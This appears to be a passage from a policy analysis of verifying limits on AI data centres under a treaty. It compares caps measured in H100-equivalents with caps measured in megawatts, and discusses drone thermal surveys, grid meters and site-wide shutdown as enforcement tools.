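Analysts can sometimes see from the air whether a data center is running. In *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, the monitoring company SynMax describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data center unit with a reported startup date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling equipment was installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the unit was not yet running. The same kind of survey could reveal that a site was running when its owner said it was closed. However, this is a vendor's account of its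 own product, and a drone might miss a few racks in a large hall. A power meter would do better, because one NVL72 rack draws 145 kW, which would stand out against a reading that should be close to zero.

### Megawatts or H100e as the legal limit

With an inventory in place, a limit in H100e is simpler than an efficiency-adjusted power cap. Under the earlier target of 124,000 H100e per site, inspectors would allow 690 NVL72s or 425 CloudMatrix systems, and they would need only the number of chips and an agreed rating for each model. The adjusted cap also requires those ratings, plus each model's power draw, and it has to change whenever the operator changes its hardware. The adjusted cap would also be harder to defend in Washington, because it would give an American site 100 MW and a Chinese site 238 MW, while a limit in H100e would be the same for both countries.

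A plain megawatt limit is simpler still, but it allows more computing as chips improve. If a treaty froze Google's Omaha site at its present 237 MW, the chips that Epoch AI expects there in 2028 would still raise its capacity from 199,000 to about 540,000 H100e. A limit in H100e would prevent that increase, as long as the parties agreed on a rating for each new chip.

The better argument for capping megawatts is that engineers can enforce the cap physically. A utility can size a site's transformers and circuit breakers to carry only the agreed load. No comparable device limits H100e. Suppose the operator of an Ascend site with a 238 MW connection deceived the inspectors and filled the site with NVL72s. The connection would limit the site to about 295,000 H100e, which is still 2.4 times its allowance. Without a limit on the connection, the operator could keep expanding until someone discovered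 that the inventory was false.

The utility would normally answer to the government that the treaty is meant to restrain, so the other side would want its own meter at the connection. It would also want to watch for new sources of power. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images partly by their substations and backup generators, so a large addition might be visible.

The same connection also lets the parties shut down an entire site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt, because consolidation lets an operator cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. The operator or its government would still have to agree to the shutdown, but anyone with a meter could confirm that the power was off.

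A limit in megawatts would also be useful if inspections stopped, as they did under New START, because the register would start to go out of date as soon as an operator replaced its chips. A treaty could therefore set its main limit in H100e and fall back on the lower power limit that the default factor implies whenever inspectors lost access.

Outsiders might have trouble confirming the reduction. An Ascend site cut from 238 MW to 100 MW would still have all its cooling equipment on the roof, so counting the units would show no change. Outsiders would need permission to fly a drone in the country's airspace for a thermal survey, and they would need the utility's help to get grid records. Before any dispute arises, the parties could install sealed meters that report remotely. A government that had expelled the inspectors could disconnect the meters too, but the other side would know at once.
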